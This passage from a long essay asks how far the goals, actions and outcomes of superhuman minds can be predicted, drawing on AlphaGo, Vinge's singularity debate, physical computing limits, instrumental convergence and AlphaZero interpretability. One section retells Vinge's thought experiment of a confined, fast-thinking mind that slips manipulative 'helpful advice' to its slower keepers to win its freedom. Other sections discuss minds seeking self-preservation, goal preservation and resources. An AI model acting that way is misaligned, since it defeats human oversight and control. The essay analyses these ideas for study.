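On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally above one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Players normally avoided this because it lets the opponent secure a lot of territory along the side. One of the commentators at first thought it was a mistake, and Lee took more than ten minutes to reply. DeepMind reported that a network in AlphaGo trained to predict human moves put the chance of a person playing there at about one in ten thousand, but the program's search selected the move anyway. AlphaGo won the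 game, and professionals came to regard the stone as an important part of its position, though nobody can replay the game without it to measure its contribution.

Spectators had as much trouble judging the position as predicting the moves. Yudkowsky (2016) reports in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* that eighth- and ninth-dan professionals analysing the first two games thought Lee was doing well until the advantage somehow shifted. Yudkowsky suspected that they had misread the board and that Lee's chances had been falling slowly all along. AlphaGo aimed to maximise its probability of winning, even if only by half a point, so it had no reason to build the visible lead that people expect from a strong player. Someone who knew AlphaGo's goal could have forecast the result and still been wrong about how the game would look halfway through.

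During the third game, Yudkowsky posted that if you think X is the best move and AlphaGo plays Y, you should conclude that you misjudged X or Y, not that AlphaGo made an error. In the fourth game, Lee found an unexpected move of his own, move 78, which AlphaGo's network had also given a probability of about one in ten thousand. AlphaGo then played several moves that really were bad, and lost. Yudkowsky admitted in an added note that the loss at least partly invalidated his post, and described the program as probably "superhuman with bugs". He maintained that his rule holds for chess programs, which had been far stronger than people for years.

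The rule is a matter of probabilities. Suppose that in a given position a program has a 1 in 50 chance of playing a strong move that looks terrible to the observer, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of playing a terrible move. When a terrible-looking move appears, the odds are twenty to one that it is strong. For a beginner who plays a strong move of this kind once in 1,000 positions and a terrible one once in ten, the odds are a hundred to one that it is terrible. The move looks the same to the observer in both cases, so the observer has to rely on what is already known about the player. In March 2016, people did not yet know enough about AlphaGo to be as sure as Yudkowsky was.

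### What the forecaster has to know

The passenger in Yudkowsky's example knows that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city. He will also recognise the airport when he sees it. More generally, to predict an outcome without predicting the actions, a person has to know the agent's goal, be able to recognise success, and have good reason to think the agent can achieve the goal.

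If the observer is wrong about the goal, the agent's ability makes the forecast worse. Suppose a grandmaster has taken a bribe to lose to a player rated 800 points lower. A spectator who doesn't know about the bribe expects the grandmaster to score 0.99, but the true figure is close to zero, because a grandmaster can lose on purpose more reliably than a clumsy player, who might win by accident.

An observer who doesn't know an agent's goal can try to infer it. Arbital suggests that if the agent's past actions have all had some easily described consequence, that consequence may be what it wants, and we can expect its future actions to have it too. A chess player can learn this way that an opponent plays to win. But the method can't distinguish between two goals that have led to the same behavior so far. A driver who has gone to the airport every morning may be a taxi driver, or may work in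 the airport's kitchen and not plan to go there on Sunday.

Even a correctly identified goal does not specify most of what will happen. Yampolskiy points out that infinitely many paths lead to any desirable state of the world, and he thinks the great majority are unsafe, mostly because of side effects. The passenger can be confident of reaching the airport without knowing whether his friend will run a red light. If he cares about red lights, he needs to know that his friend does too. Yampolskiy adds that in most real cases people may know the goal only in abstract terms, such as making the world better.

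Some goals make success hard to recognise. Suppose a very capable agent sincerely sets out to give a country the best possible constitution. An observer may be sure that it will succeed and still have no idea what to expect, because people disagree about which constitutions are good. No later event would clearly show that the forecast was wrong. The observer would also struggle to establish that the agent was capable, since a track record is a list of recognised successes. In Go, by contrast, the rules determine who has won once the game is over, even if experts can't tell beforehand.

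Knowing an agent's goal is of little use in predicting the outcome without evidence of its capability. Everybody knew before the match in Seoul that AlphaGo would try to win. Lee predicted that he would win by five games to none or four to one, but he lost by four to one. He had some reason for his prediction, because the program's best-known result was a victory in October 2015 over Fan Hui, a professional ranked far below Lee.

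The agent must also be capable enough for the particular task and opposition it faces. Even the best driver can't reach an airport if the only bridge to it has collapsed. The Elo formula gives two equally strong opponents an expected score of 0.5 each, however strong they are. A person watching two superhuman minds with conflicting goals might know exactly what each one wanted and still be unable to predict which would get it.

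### Options the observer never thought of

A forecaster who meets all these conditions may still face an agent with options the forecaster has never conceived. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. This person would understand running river water over nearby surfaces but not a drawing of an air conditioner, because air conditioners rely on facts about pressure and heat that nobody knew then. In the article's terms, an agent is "strongly" uncontainable if it knows facts that let it win in ways the observer couldn't recognise as winning even after being shown them.

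Suppose this person learns that people a thousand years later will badly want cool houses and will be very good at making things. The person can predict that the houses will be at least as cool as river water could make them, because the builders could use river water. But the person has no good way to tell how much cooler the houses might be. Yudkowsky makes the same point about a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If you know of a plan that would produce a certain number, you should expect the machine to make at least that many, unless the plan has a flaw you don't know about. You can't set a maximum, because the machine may find better plans that you haven't thought of.

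Predicting only the outcome also leaves out the side effects. The eleventh-century forecaster who correctly predicted cool houses would not have guessed that, for several decades of the twentieth century, the gases in many cooling machines would damage the ozone layer.

In a very small domain, a more intelligent player has no better strategies left to discover. A perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategy, since people can play that game perfectly too. Arbital warns that this holds only if the player is confined to the game. A machine that gained internet access might offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the opponent. To predict the limits of what a capable agent can achieve, a forecaster must therefore list everything it can do, which is easy for moves on a nine-square board but very hard in most other settings.

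Unfamiliar options don't prove that a mind is superior, either. Arbital notes that a program less competent than a person can surprise people by searching a part of the problem that they find hard to explore.

### What remains of Vinge's claim

Vinge's metaphor left room for new models where the old ones fail, and one of these is predicting an outcome from someone's goals. This method doesn't require working through the intermediate steps, as ordinary extrapolation does. The passenger can predict where he will arrive without even knowing where in the city he started.

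Vinge was therefore largely right about actions. Outside very simple domains, people should not expect to foresee the steps of a more capable mind, and a novelist, who has to write those steps down, is stuck. Vinge's claim fails for outcomes when people know what the mind wants, can tell whether it has succeeded, and have seen enough of its work to trust its ability. If they don't know what it wants, they can forecast only what would be true of any capable mind, whatever its goals.

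## What can be foreseen about any mind, however capable

In the 1998 debate, several critics argued that people could foresee a good deal about superhuman minds without knowing what any particular one wanted. They worried partly about the effect of the word "unknowable". Sandberg had complained that many discussions of the singularity end with someone saying that nobody can predict anything about the world after it, much as religious believers end an argument by appealing to the will of God. Hanson agreed and called "unknowable" a mental block. He added that many of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked people for trying to analyze the world after the singularity, and he asked Vinge to rebuke the fans.

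Vinge answered that he himself liked to speculate about superhuman minds, despite his intuition that they were unknowable, and that such speculation was a matter of life and death if the transition was gradual. In the mailing-list exchange between Finney and colleagues, he added that he usually began by admitting he had no business doing it. He preferred to write several scenarios, which could contradict one another, and to look for symptoms that would show which one was coming true. For example, he thought that lasting unemployment due to technology, rather than jobs moving to new industries, would be a sign that the singularity was developing. People could learn from such a sign that the singularity was coming, but they could learn little about what would follow it.

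Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist and another of the thirteen commenters, asked what "unpredictable" would have to mean. He considered an event at least partly predictable if people have grounds for giving different probabilities to different outcomes. Before the 1996 American presidential election, for example, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence justified a very high probability. A forecaster can meet this low standard by ruling out a single possible future, but a forecast is useful only if it rules out something people care about.

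### Limits that intelligence cannot remove

The firmest forecasts come from mathematics, because a proof holds for every mind. Nielsen's example was the Succinct Circuit Value problem, which is to work out whether a network of simple logic gates will output 0 or 1. This is easy when the whole network is written out, but the succinct version provides only a short set of rules for finding any gate's type and connections from its number. If the gate numbers have *n* binary digits, there can be 2ⁿ gates, so a slightly longer description can describe a much larger network.

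Mathematicians have proved that no ordinary program can solve every case of this problem in time that grows only as a fixed power of the description's length. Most specialists expect the problem to be hard for quantum computers too, but nobody has proved it, although Nielsen wrote that the existing proof covers them.

This kind of limit is little evidence of how a superhuman mind would fare against people. Perfect play in chess, generalised to boards of any size, is also provably intractable, yet Deep Blue beat Kasparov without solving chess, because it only had to play better than he did.

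Physical laws are a little less secure than theorems, because they rest on observation. Nielsen's best-known example is that no one can send a signal faster than light. Under Einstein's special theory of relativity, anyone who could do so could also send messages into the past. Suppose a ship leaves Earth at 60 per cent of the speed of light, and both sides have a transmitter whose signals arrive instantly by the sender's own reckoning:

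1. Ten years after departure, Earth sends the ship a question. Moving clocks run slow, by a factor of 1.25 at this speed, so the ship's clock shows 8 years when the question arrives.
2. The ship replies at once. From the ship's point of view Earth is the one moving, so Earth's clock runs slow and shows 8/1.25 = 6.4 years.
3. The answer therefore reaches Earth 3.6 years before anyone there has asked the question.

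Physicists have never observed a signal travelling faster than light and have strong theoretical reasons to think it impossible. If they are right, a superhuman mind on Earth that sends a question to a probe four light years away will wait at least eight years for the answer.

Nielsen's other example from physics concerns copying. A quantum bit can be in state 0, in state 1, or in a combination of both. Suppose a machine copies 0 as 00 and 1 as 11. The equations of quantum mechanics are linear, so the machine must act on each part of a combination separately and add the results. From an equal combination of 0 and 1 it produces

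(00 + 11)/√2

whereas two independent copies of that combination would be

(00 + 01 + 10 + 11)/2

No machine can copy every unknown quantum state. Two groups of researchers noticed this in 1982, using only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s. Nielsen concluded that people can use existing theories to discover limits on future technology without knowing what the technology will be. But the limit on copying quantum states doesn't apply to ordinary computer files, so a superhuman mind that ran as a conventional program could still make many copies of itself.

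Vinge once suggested that after the singularity, any goal might be attainable if humans could state it and measure success objectively. He later granted that Nielsen had found clear goals that are unattainable. However, he told another critic, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, that some apparently immutable barriers "may simply be misconceptions on our part". Einstein's physics set a speed limit that Newton's lacked, but it kept nearly all of Newton's successful predictions, so a superhuman physicist would probably find exceptions to today's laws only in conditions nobody has yet tested.

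Nielsen accepted that his constraints were arguably not very interesting. He wasn't sure anyone could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would develop, since they are hard to forecast even in our current society.

### The most a kilogram can compute

Physics also limits how fast any mind can think with a given amount of matter. Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, worked out the limits for an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. To perform a logical operation, a computer must move from one physical state to another that is distinguishable from it. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for this, which gets shorter as the available energy *E* increases. The greatest possible number of operations per second is

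*N* = 2*E*/(π*ħ*)

where *ħ*, the reduced Planck constant, is about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds. By *E* = *mc*², a kilogram contains about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so *N* is about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰. A cleverer design can't raise this total. If the computer divides its energy among more logic gates, each gate runs more slowly.

A system's memory depends on how many distinguishable states it can be in, since a system with 2ᵐ states can store *m* bits. Lloyd also considered a kilogram squeezed into a black hole and a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus.

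| One-kilogram computer | Operations per second | Memory in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimate laptop, one litre | 5 × 10⁵⁰ | 2 × 10³¹ |
| Black hole | 5 × 10⁵⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Ordinary matter | about 10⁴⁰ | about 10²⁵ |

Lloyd stresses that engineers may never reach these limits. To use all its energy, the ultimate laptop would have to turn its matter into something like a thermonuclear explosion, with a temperature of about a billion degrees. Removing errors would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output. Gravity may lower the limits further. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* (2005) derives limits a thousand times lower than Lloyd's for computers that do many operations in parallel, and a billion times lower for those that do them one after another.

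Even Lloyd's more generous limit puts some tasks out of reach. A computer working through a circuit of 2³⁰⁰ gates at 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ gates per second would need about 10²² times the present age of the universe. But the limit is so high that we can infer little from it about everyday life, and almost any future that people have imagined would fit within it. Estimates of the human brain's computing power vary enormously, but a common one is 10¹⁵ operations per second. By that estimate, a kilogram of ordinary matter at Lloyd's limit for such matter could do the work of 10²⁵ brains, or more than a thousand trillion for every person alive.

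### What competition would select for

Physical limits only show what a mind can't do. If there are several rival minds, competition also gives some idea of what they will do. Finney was referring to this when he mentioned Hanson's reasoning from selection.

Suppose that 99 per cent of all machine minds, measured by the resources they control, spend much of their income on art, and their resources grow by 5 per cent a year. The other 1 per cent reinvest nearly everything, and their resources grow by 10 per cent a year. After about 99 years, the second group controls half of the total, and after another 99 years it controls 99 per cent. An observer can calculate this without understanding what any of the minds think.

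Bostrom similarly argued that economic rationality would make some behaviour of independent, competing agents predictable. For instance, if a new processor did twice as much work for the same energy, rivals who had to pay for energy would tend to adopt it, whatever they were computing.

Bostrom also predicted that a superintelligence would colonise space in an expanding sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. This conflicts with Vinge's suggestion that we see no alien civilisations because they are too strange for us to interact with. In his reply to another critic, David Brin, Vinge wrote that self-destruction would explain why we see none better than the singularity does. The lack of visible aliens doesn't refute Bostrom's prediction, since there may be no superhuman minds close enough for us to notice.

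The argument from competition fails if there is only one dominant mind, and Bostrom suspected that there might be. A single mind could grow as slowly as it liked, and so could a group of minds that could enforce an agreement. Selection also requires the fast growers to keep reinvesting, and a mind that can rewrite itself might stop after fifty years. Even if the forecast is right, it covers only growth, not whether the fast growers will employ people, ignore them or take their land.

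### The creators' values

Bostrom thought that people might be able to predict much more from the values of whoever builds the first superintelligence. He reasoned in four steps:

1. People will create the first superintelligence, or become it, so they can influence what it values.
2. Unless they make a serious mistake, it will share its creators' values, and it will not later change the most fundamental ones.
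3. Its technology will give it great power to make the world conform to those values.
4. So the world will end up in the state that contains as much as possible of whatever the creators valued.

He called this the track hypothesis. The future contains a small number of tracks, one for each value that influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence appears. Once on a track, events will follow it to the end.

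This view helps explain why Bostrom objected so strongly to the idea of total unpredictability, which would leave nobody a reason to steer towards a good outcome. His objection doesn't show that the future is predictable, since a discouraging claim may be true. But people need only modest knowledge to have a reason to steer. A doctor can have good reason to prescribe a drug without knowing how a particular patient will respond, as long as the drug improves the patient's chances.

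Bostrom cautioned that even someone who knew which value would win might not know what the world would look like. For example, they might know that the superintelligence wanted as much pleasure as possible but not which arrangement of matter would produce it. A much simpler problem with the same difficulty is finding the smallest square box that holds 17 square tiles of equal size. The goal is easy to state, but the best known arrangement is an irregular jumble with tiles at odd angles, and nobody has proved that it is the best. Bostrom also pointed out that even if people knew how the superintelligence would arrange matter, they might be unable to imagine what it would be like to live in that world.

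The second step is the weakest. In 1998 Bostrom treated a superintelligence with unintended values as the result of a serious mistake. He could imagine one whose sole purpose was to fill the universe with park benches, but found it hard to see why anyone would choose to build it. By 2014 he was much more worried. *Instrumental divergence* (Gallow, 2024) explains that Bostrom then argued that a superintelligence could have any goal, and sketched a case for fearing that its creation would lead to catastrophe by default. If mistakes are normal, the creators' values are a poor guide to the outcome. The hypothesis also assumes that one value will determine the outcome. Two superintelligences with different values might instead divide the available matter between them, and the world would then not reach the end state that either value favors.

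### Sub-goals that serve most goals

An observer who knows nothing about a mind's final goal might still be able to guess some of its intermediate goals. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that minds with very different goals would use many of the same means, and Bostrom later developed the idea under the name "instrumental convergence". The shared sub-goals he listed are staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, thinking better, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. For example, a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of π could calculate more of them with more computers. Bostrom thought that in many situations such a machine would have a reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove possible threats, and that humans might be both resources and threats.

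The philosopher Gallow objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he doesn't try to become a billionaire, because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, a superintelligence that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and gather resources, since that would delay the milk.

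Gallow then tests the thesis with decision theory. A number *D*(*W*) represents how well each possible world *W* would satisfy the mind's desires. To model complete ignorance of those desires, he in effect draws the numbers at random. Every world has the same average value, values above and below the average are equally likely, and the value of one world gives no information about the value of any other. In a single choice between two acts, the mind is then equally likely to prefer either, even if one act is to seize all the iron on Earth and the other is to do nothing.

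With three or more options, a small bias appears. If the values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the likely spread of an act's expected value around the average is proportional to

‖*P*‖ = √(*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …)

where *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the probabilities of the worlds that the act might bring about. If the act leads to one world for certain, ‖*P*‖ is 1. If it leads to any of four worlds with equal probability, ‖*P*‖ is √(4 × 1/16), or 0.5. Good and bad worlds tend to cancel out in an uncertain act, so a more certain one is more likely to be the best option, and also more likely to be the worst. In Gallow's illustration, the mind has a 38, 33 or 29 per cent chance of choosing each of three acts, instead of a third each.

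When the mind faces a series of decisions, Gallow finds that it is also biased towards keeping its desires and towards acts that leave it more choices later. For example, one door might lead to a single outcome and another to a room where the mind can choose among three. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, it will take the second door three times out of four. Acquiring resources or staying alive may sometimes keep more choices open, but Gallow finds no general bias towards either. He concludes that the biases give at most weak support to Bostrom's fear of catastrophe.

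This result depends heavily on drawing desires at random. In Gallow's model, a mind that loves a world with 1,000 paperclips is no more likely than any other mind to love a world with 1,001. Goals that people train into a machine would probably be less erratic, and a mind that always wants more of something can usually use more resources. Gallow also sets aside the possibility that training a machine for a task makes it likely to want to do that task. He reasonably argues that ignorance of a mind's goals isn't enough to predict that it will seek power, but a forecaster who knows that its goal has no upper limit has more reason to predict this.

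Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, reject the one item on Bostrom's list that Gallow supports, the preservation of goals. They argue that a rational agent does not have to keep its goals, because a machine that stops wanting digits of π is not failing to pursue anything it still wants. This seems right for a goal that fades. It is less convincing when the machine must decide whether to press a button that will replace the goal, because it still wants the digits when it decides and can foresee that pressing the button will mean fewer of them.

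In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin points out that the argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. Suppose a machine with one van is 99.98 per cent certain to deliver the milk, and a second van would raise this to 99.99 per cent. If any increase in probability counts as a reason to act, the machine always has some reason to acquire more, but if tiny increases don't count, it may have no reason to buy the second van.

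Even if most superhuman minds do seek resources, this describes only how they would pursue their goals, not what those goals are. A mind would begin by mining the same asteroids whether it planned to use all the matter in the solar system to calculate π or to build hospitals.

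## Faster minds and minds that differ in kind

Lloyd's limits allow machines that think vastly faster than people. How hard such a machine would be to understand depends on whether it would have a faster human sort of mind or a different kind of mind. In 1993, Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for a human-equivalent mind that runs faster, and "strong superhumanity" for a mind that surpasses ours in more than speed.

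### The prisoner and the dog

Vinge introduced weak superhumanity while arguing against Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology. Drexler thought people could confine superhuman machines or bind them with rules, then examine their results and use those results safely. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being shut in a house, with limited data access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally led to freedom within a few years of the prisoner's own time.

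If the masters spend an hour discussing a piece of advice, the prisoner has 114 years to plan what to say next. But a reply that takes the masters five seconds to speak takes 58 days to reach the prisoner, who has very little to think about in all that time. If the masters accept only a yes or a no to questions they chose, a few more centuries of thought may not help. The prisoner's best hope is that they will act on open-ended advice, which is what people would want from a superhuman machine.

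Vinge expected a weakly superhuman mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time, which the mind would experience as tens of thousands of years. He also wrote that after a few thousand years, a mind of fixed capacity would look more like a repeating tape loop than a person. At a million times human speed, three thousand years would take just over a day of outside time.

To show that strong superhumanity is more than speed, Vinge imagined running a dog's mind very fast and asked whether a thousand years of living as a dog would add up to any human insight. Alexander Chislenko, another of the 1998 commenters, made the same point about insects. He wrote that if engineers could model a small insect's intelligence and then got a million times more memory and speed, they would only have a lot of very fast insects.

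The dog example shows that speed can't make up for everything a mind lacks, but it doesn't show that humans lack anything speed can't make up for. A sped-up human could spend the thousand years reading, doing mathematics and studying how brains work. Vinge added that we might see something different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up. A human with a thousand years might at least attempt such rewiring, which a dog will never do.

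Vinge found it hard to say what strong superhumanity would be like. He expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate at widely varying rates, some far higher than speech or writing allows. Pieces of a self could then be copied and merged, and a self could grow or shrink to fit the problem. In the exchange between Finney and colleagues, he wrote that speeding up "uploads", people whose minds run on computers, would produce only weak superhumanity. The uploads would seem superhuman to outsiders, but they would not become much greater within themselves, and even if they were immortal, they would stay within the limits of their original blueprint.

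### Speed, numbers and quality

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster, which makes it an extreme case of Vinge's weak superhumanity. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, organised so that together they far outperform any existing system in many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

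An example of the first form is a copy of a human brain that runs ten thousand times faster than the original and could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

Damien Sullivan argued on the 1998 mailing list that the second form already exists. He had heard that no one person can fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel, so companies can already produce things that no individual mind can grasp. The head of such a company is an ordinary human whose decisions rest on a superhuman amount of work by others. Bostrom's definition excludes today's companies, because a collective superintelligence has to outperform them too, but they differ from one only in degree. In 1999 more than 50,000 people played a game of chess against Kasparov over the internet, voting on each move after reading advice from a few strong young players. Kasparov won, but it took him 62 moves and four months, and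 he would have easily beaten nearly all of the voters individually.

Quality is the hardest of the three to define. Bostrom illustrated it with the gap between humans and other animals, and with people who lack one mental ability but whose minds otherwise work normally. Some intelligent people can't recognise faces, even those of their own families. If some people lack an ability that most people have, there may be useful abilities that all humans lack. But people who can't recognise faces often learn to identify others by voice, hair or walk. They reach many of the same conclusions more slowly, and humans might similarly be able to work out slowly what a mind with abilities they lack would conclude.

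Chess programs show how quality can beat speed. AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 successor to AlphaGo, learned chess by playing against itself. It examined about a thousandth as many positions per second as the Stockfish of the time and still beat it convincingly, because it judged each position better. However, AlphaZero also did far more arithmetic on each position, so its advantage may be partly one of computing power if we count multiplications instead of positions.

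Bostrom thought any of the three forms could in time build the other two, so in the long run they could all achieve the same things. Until then, a quality superintelligence might solve problems that the others could not in practice solve directly. This is a weaker claim than saying that a quality superintelligence could have thoughts that humans could never have access to.

### The argument from universality

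A mind would differ from ours in kind, in the strictest sense, if it could understand something that no human could understand with any amount of time, paper and teaching. One argument against this possibility starts from Turing's work of 1936. Turing described a single machine that can do the work of any other computing machine, by reading a description of the other machine and carrying out its steps one at a time. Modern computers are universal in this way, apart from their limited memory, which is why one laptop can run a chess program, a weather model and a spreadsheet. The argument goes as follows:

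1. A superhuman mind's thinking would be a computation, which any universal machine could carry out with enough time and memory.
2. A person with a pencil and enough paper can follow the steps of any program, and so is universal in the same sense.
3. So a person with enough time and paper could carry out every step of a superhuman mind's thinking.
4. Anyone who can carry out every step of a piece of thinking can understand it.
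5. So people could understand anything that a superhuman mind understands.

Sullivan used this reasoning to argue against the idea that some minds could be intrinsically incomprehensible to people. He granted that a superhuman mind might think faster, or have ideas with more parts than a human memory can hold, but he compared these differences to the one between a computer with 16 megabytes of memory and one with 4 kilobytes. A difference in kind would be like the one between any computer and a wristwatch, and he had seen nothing to suggest that anything is above us in the way that we are above a wristwatch.

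Hanson reached a similar conclusion by considering language. In his 1998 comment he doubted that comprehension follows a single ranking, with each creature unable to understand anything much more intelligent than itself. Our theories of language, logic and computation all distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a wide range of claims, and far more restricted ones. Humans gained this generality when they acquired general language. Goldfish lack it, and Hanson thought they fail to understand us mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract understanding. If so, their failure doesn't show that we would be unable to understand superintelligent minds, because we already have the ability that goldfish lack, and Hanson saw no later step of the same importance. He accepted that understanding the most competitive new minds might require new concepts, but saw little reason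 to think that nobody could explain those concepts to us.

The physicist David Deutsch made the boldest claim of this kind in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he describes people as "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be explained. He argues that many systems improve gradually and then make a sudden jump to universality. Roman numerals never made the jump. Their largest standard symbol stands for a thousand, so without new symbols a million takes a thousand Ms. Ten digits whose value depends on their position can express every whole number. Someone might invent a more compact notation, but it couldn't express a whole number that the digits can't. Deutsch believes that human thought has made a similar jump in its ability to explain things.

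Deutsch considers what would follow if another being had an explanation that we couldn't grasp. If we only thought too slowly or remembered too little to grasp it, we could overcome that with writing and computers. Any other obstacle would make part of the world inexplicable to us in principle, and Deutsch thinks that believing this is no better than believing in the supernatural.

If Hanson and Deutsch are right, people have already crossed the most important threshold, and rankings with several levels above the human one can't reflect differences in what minds can understand in principle.

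### Time, memory and Searle's room

Carrying out a superhuman mind's thinking by hand would take many lifetimes. AlphaZero's network does roughly one and a half billion multiplications to evaluate a single chess position. A person who did one multiplication every second, without sleeping, would finish in a little under fifty years. AlphaZero evaluates tens of thousands of positions every second as it plays.

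At the end of the fifty years, this person would have an estimate of who was winning and a list of promising moves, but would have no idea what about the position made them promising. The fourth step of the argument is therefore false, and allowing more time would not make it true.

The philosopher John Searle published the best-known illustration of this in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book written in English. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules for matching and copying symbols to produce answers so good that the people outside believe they are dealing with a Chinese speaker. Searle's own aim was to show that running a program is not enough for a machine to understand anything. Many of his critics reply that the whole system, including the man, the rule book and the notes, does understand Chinese, but on either view the man himself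 does not. Similarly, a person who carried out a superhuman mind's program by hand might become part of a system that understands something without personally understanding it.

Deutsch can accept this. He grants that today's laptops are universal computers, but he doesn't think this makes them able to explain anything. So he can't derive universal explanation from Turing's result and needs other support, such as the range of what people have come to understand. Our ancestors on the African savannah had no need to understand quantum mechanics or the insides of stars, yet their descendants understand both.

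This evidence is biased, though, because a list of the things people understand can't include anything they are unable to understand. A mind with a narrow range might also have an impressive list. The philosopher Colin McGinn has suggested that the link between brain and consciousness is one of the things we can't understand. He argues that monkeys can understand some things that rats can't, that we can understand some things that monkeys can't, and that it would be surprising if nothing were beyond us. Our long failure to explain the link is only weak evidence that he is right, since people wondered for thousands of years how children come to resemble their parents before biologists worked it out.

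Deutsch's remark about the supernatural doesn't settle the matter either. The claim that an explanation exists but humans can't grasp it is about the limits of human brains, and it involves nothing supernatural, just as nothing supernatural stops a goldfish from understanding taxation. Deutsch would answer that humans explain things and goldfish don't. That difference is real, but it shows only that humans can explain some things, not that they can explain everything.

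Memory limits are also harder to overcome than Deutsch's first branch suggests. Psychologists estimate that people can hold about four unrelated items in mind at once. Paper can store many more, but a reader can still consider only a few at a time. People manage by grouping items into larger units, as a chess master sees a castled king where a beginner sees several separate pieces. People might never grasp an idea that depended on two hundred parts at once, with no way to group them.

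Hanson answered that individuals may have such limits but humanity as a whole does not, since groups of people already understand things that no single member does. One example from mathematics is the proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry. It runs to more than ten thousand pages by about a hundred authors, and very few people have ever understood the whole proof well. But a group that understands something none of its members understands is rather like Searle's room. Humanity might understand a superhuman mind in this sense even if no individual human did.

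The universality argument therefore gives reason to doubt that minds above ours would differ from us as we differ from goldfish, but it does not prove that they would not. Even if people could in principle understand any idea, one that took three hundred years to learn would be as inaccessible to someone with a normal lifespan as one that no human mind could grasp.

### What Vinge conceded

In his reply, Vinge gave several reasons for his intuition against Hanson's view, though he apologised that some depended on assumptions about superhumans, particularly analogies with distributed systems. In such a system, many computers share a task, and processes start, split, merge and disappear as the work requires. Vinge wrote on the mailing list that when he imagined a system like this with some processes as powerful as a human mind, he saw "weird things being done to the notion of persistent identity".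 He compared the change from human to superhuman with an embryo growing into a child. The child includes everything the embryo was, but it would be odd to say that the embryo had simply been enhanced.

Vinge attached to his replies an essay he had written for a 1996 science fiction convention, to give one "possible flavor of unknowability". It begins with bacteria, which swap genes across a very wide range of types, so that losing strains pass on useful solutions to later ones. Companies do something similar when one fails and its staff take their knowledge elsewhere. He then imagined a worldwide reasoning system with billions of nodes, many of them superhuman. Some of its minds would combine to work on an extremely complex problem and later break up into smaller ones, perhaps of human size, for tasks that needed more mobility.

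This would be a very strange way to live, but Vinge explained it in a few pages that readers can follow, using examples from biology and business. People may understand in general how such a creature works even if they cannot imagine being one or predict what it will do next. This supports Hanson's point that Vinge arrived at his strangest speculations by applying concepts of mind that people already have.

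Vinge went on to concede that the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a human intellect, which is consistent with this view. He described the superhuman using Marvin Minsky's "society of mind" theory, in which a mind consists of many simple agents that work together. A superhuman's internal society would be far more complicated than ours, and at the top there might be an agent that makes decisions based on what the lower agents send up. Vinge saw this as an extension of our own situation, since self-awareness is probably a very small part of what goes on in our minds. He was amused that people cite creativity, which is largely unconscious, as something that sets them apart from "nonsentient" machines.

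The decisions of such a mind might still be hard to follow. Someone who acts on intuition often can't say what the intuition is based on. If the superhuman's self-aware part is in the same position, it can't explain its decisions to us because it doesn't know the reasons for them either.

People can sometimes work out the basis of an intuition that its owner can't explain. Experts who sort day-old chicks by sex take a long time to learn the skill and have trouble putting it into words. In 1987 the psychologists Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar interviewed an expert, worked out which contrast in shape mattered, and described it to people with no experience. After this brief lesson, the novices sorted photographs of chicks about as well as experts did. Experiments could test whether researchers can do the same for a machine's intuitions, using game-playing programs whose intuitions are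 better than any human's.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested whether some of the world's best chess players could learn ideas from AlphaZero that were new to human chess. AlphaZero can't explain its moves, so the researchers first had to find the ideas in its network.

The network turns each position into a long list of numbers, *z*. The researchers represented a concept as a list of weights, *v*, one for each number, so that the weighted sum *v*·*z* measures how strongly the concept is present. To find concepts that mattered for planning, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in a position with lines that it had considered and rejected. They looked for weights that satisfied

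*v*·*z*⁺ ≥ *v*·*z*⁻

where *z*⁺ comes from the preferred line and *z*⁻ from a rejected one. Among the weights that did this, they favoured those with as few non-zero entries as possible.

This procedure produces many candidate concepts, some of them useless or already familiar to people. To filter them, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, and kept the concept only if the weaker version then chose better moves in other positions of the same type. The concept also had to be more typical of AlphaZero's games than of games between strong human players.

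Four grandmasters then took part in three stages. First, they chose moves in positions that illustrated three or four of the concepts, with four positions for each. Next, they saw the same positions with the moves AlphaZero would have played. Finally, they were tested on new positions that illustrated the same concepts. They got no explanation in words, so they had to work out for themselves what the examples had in common.

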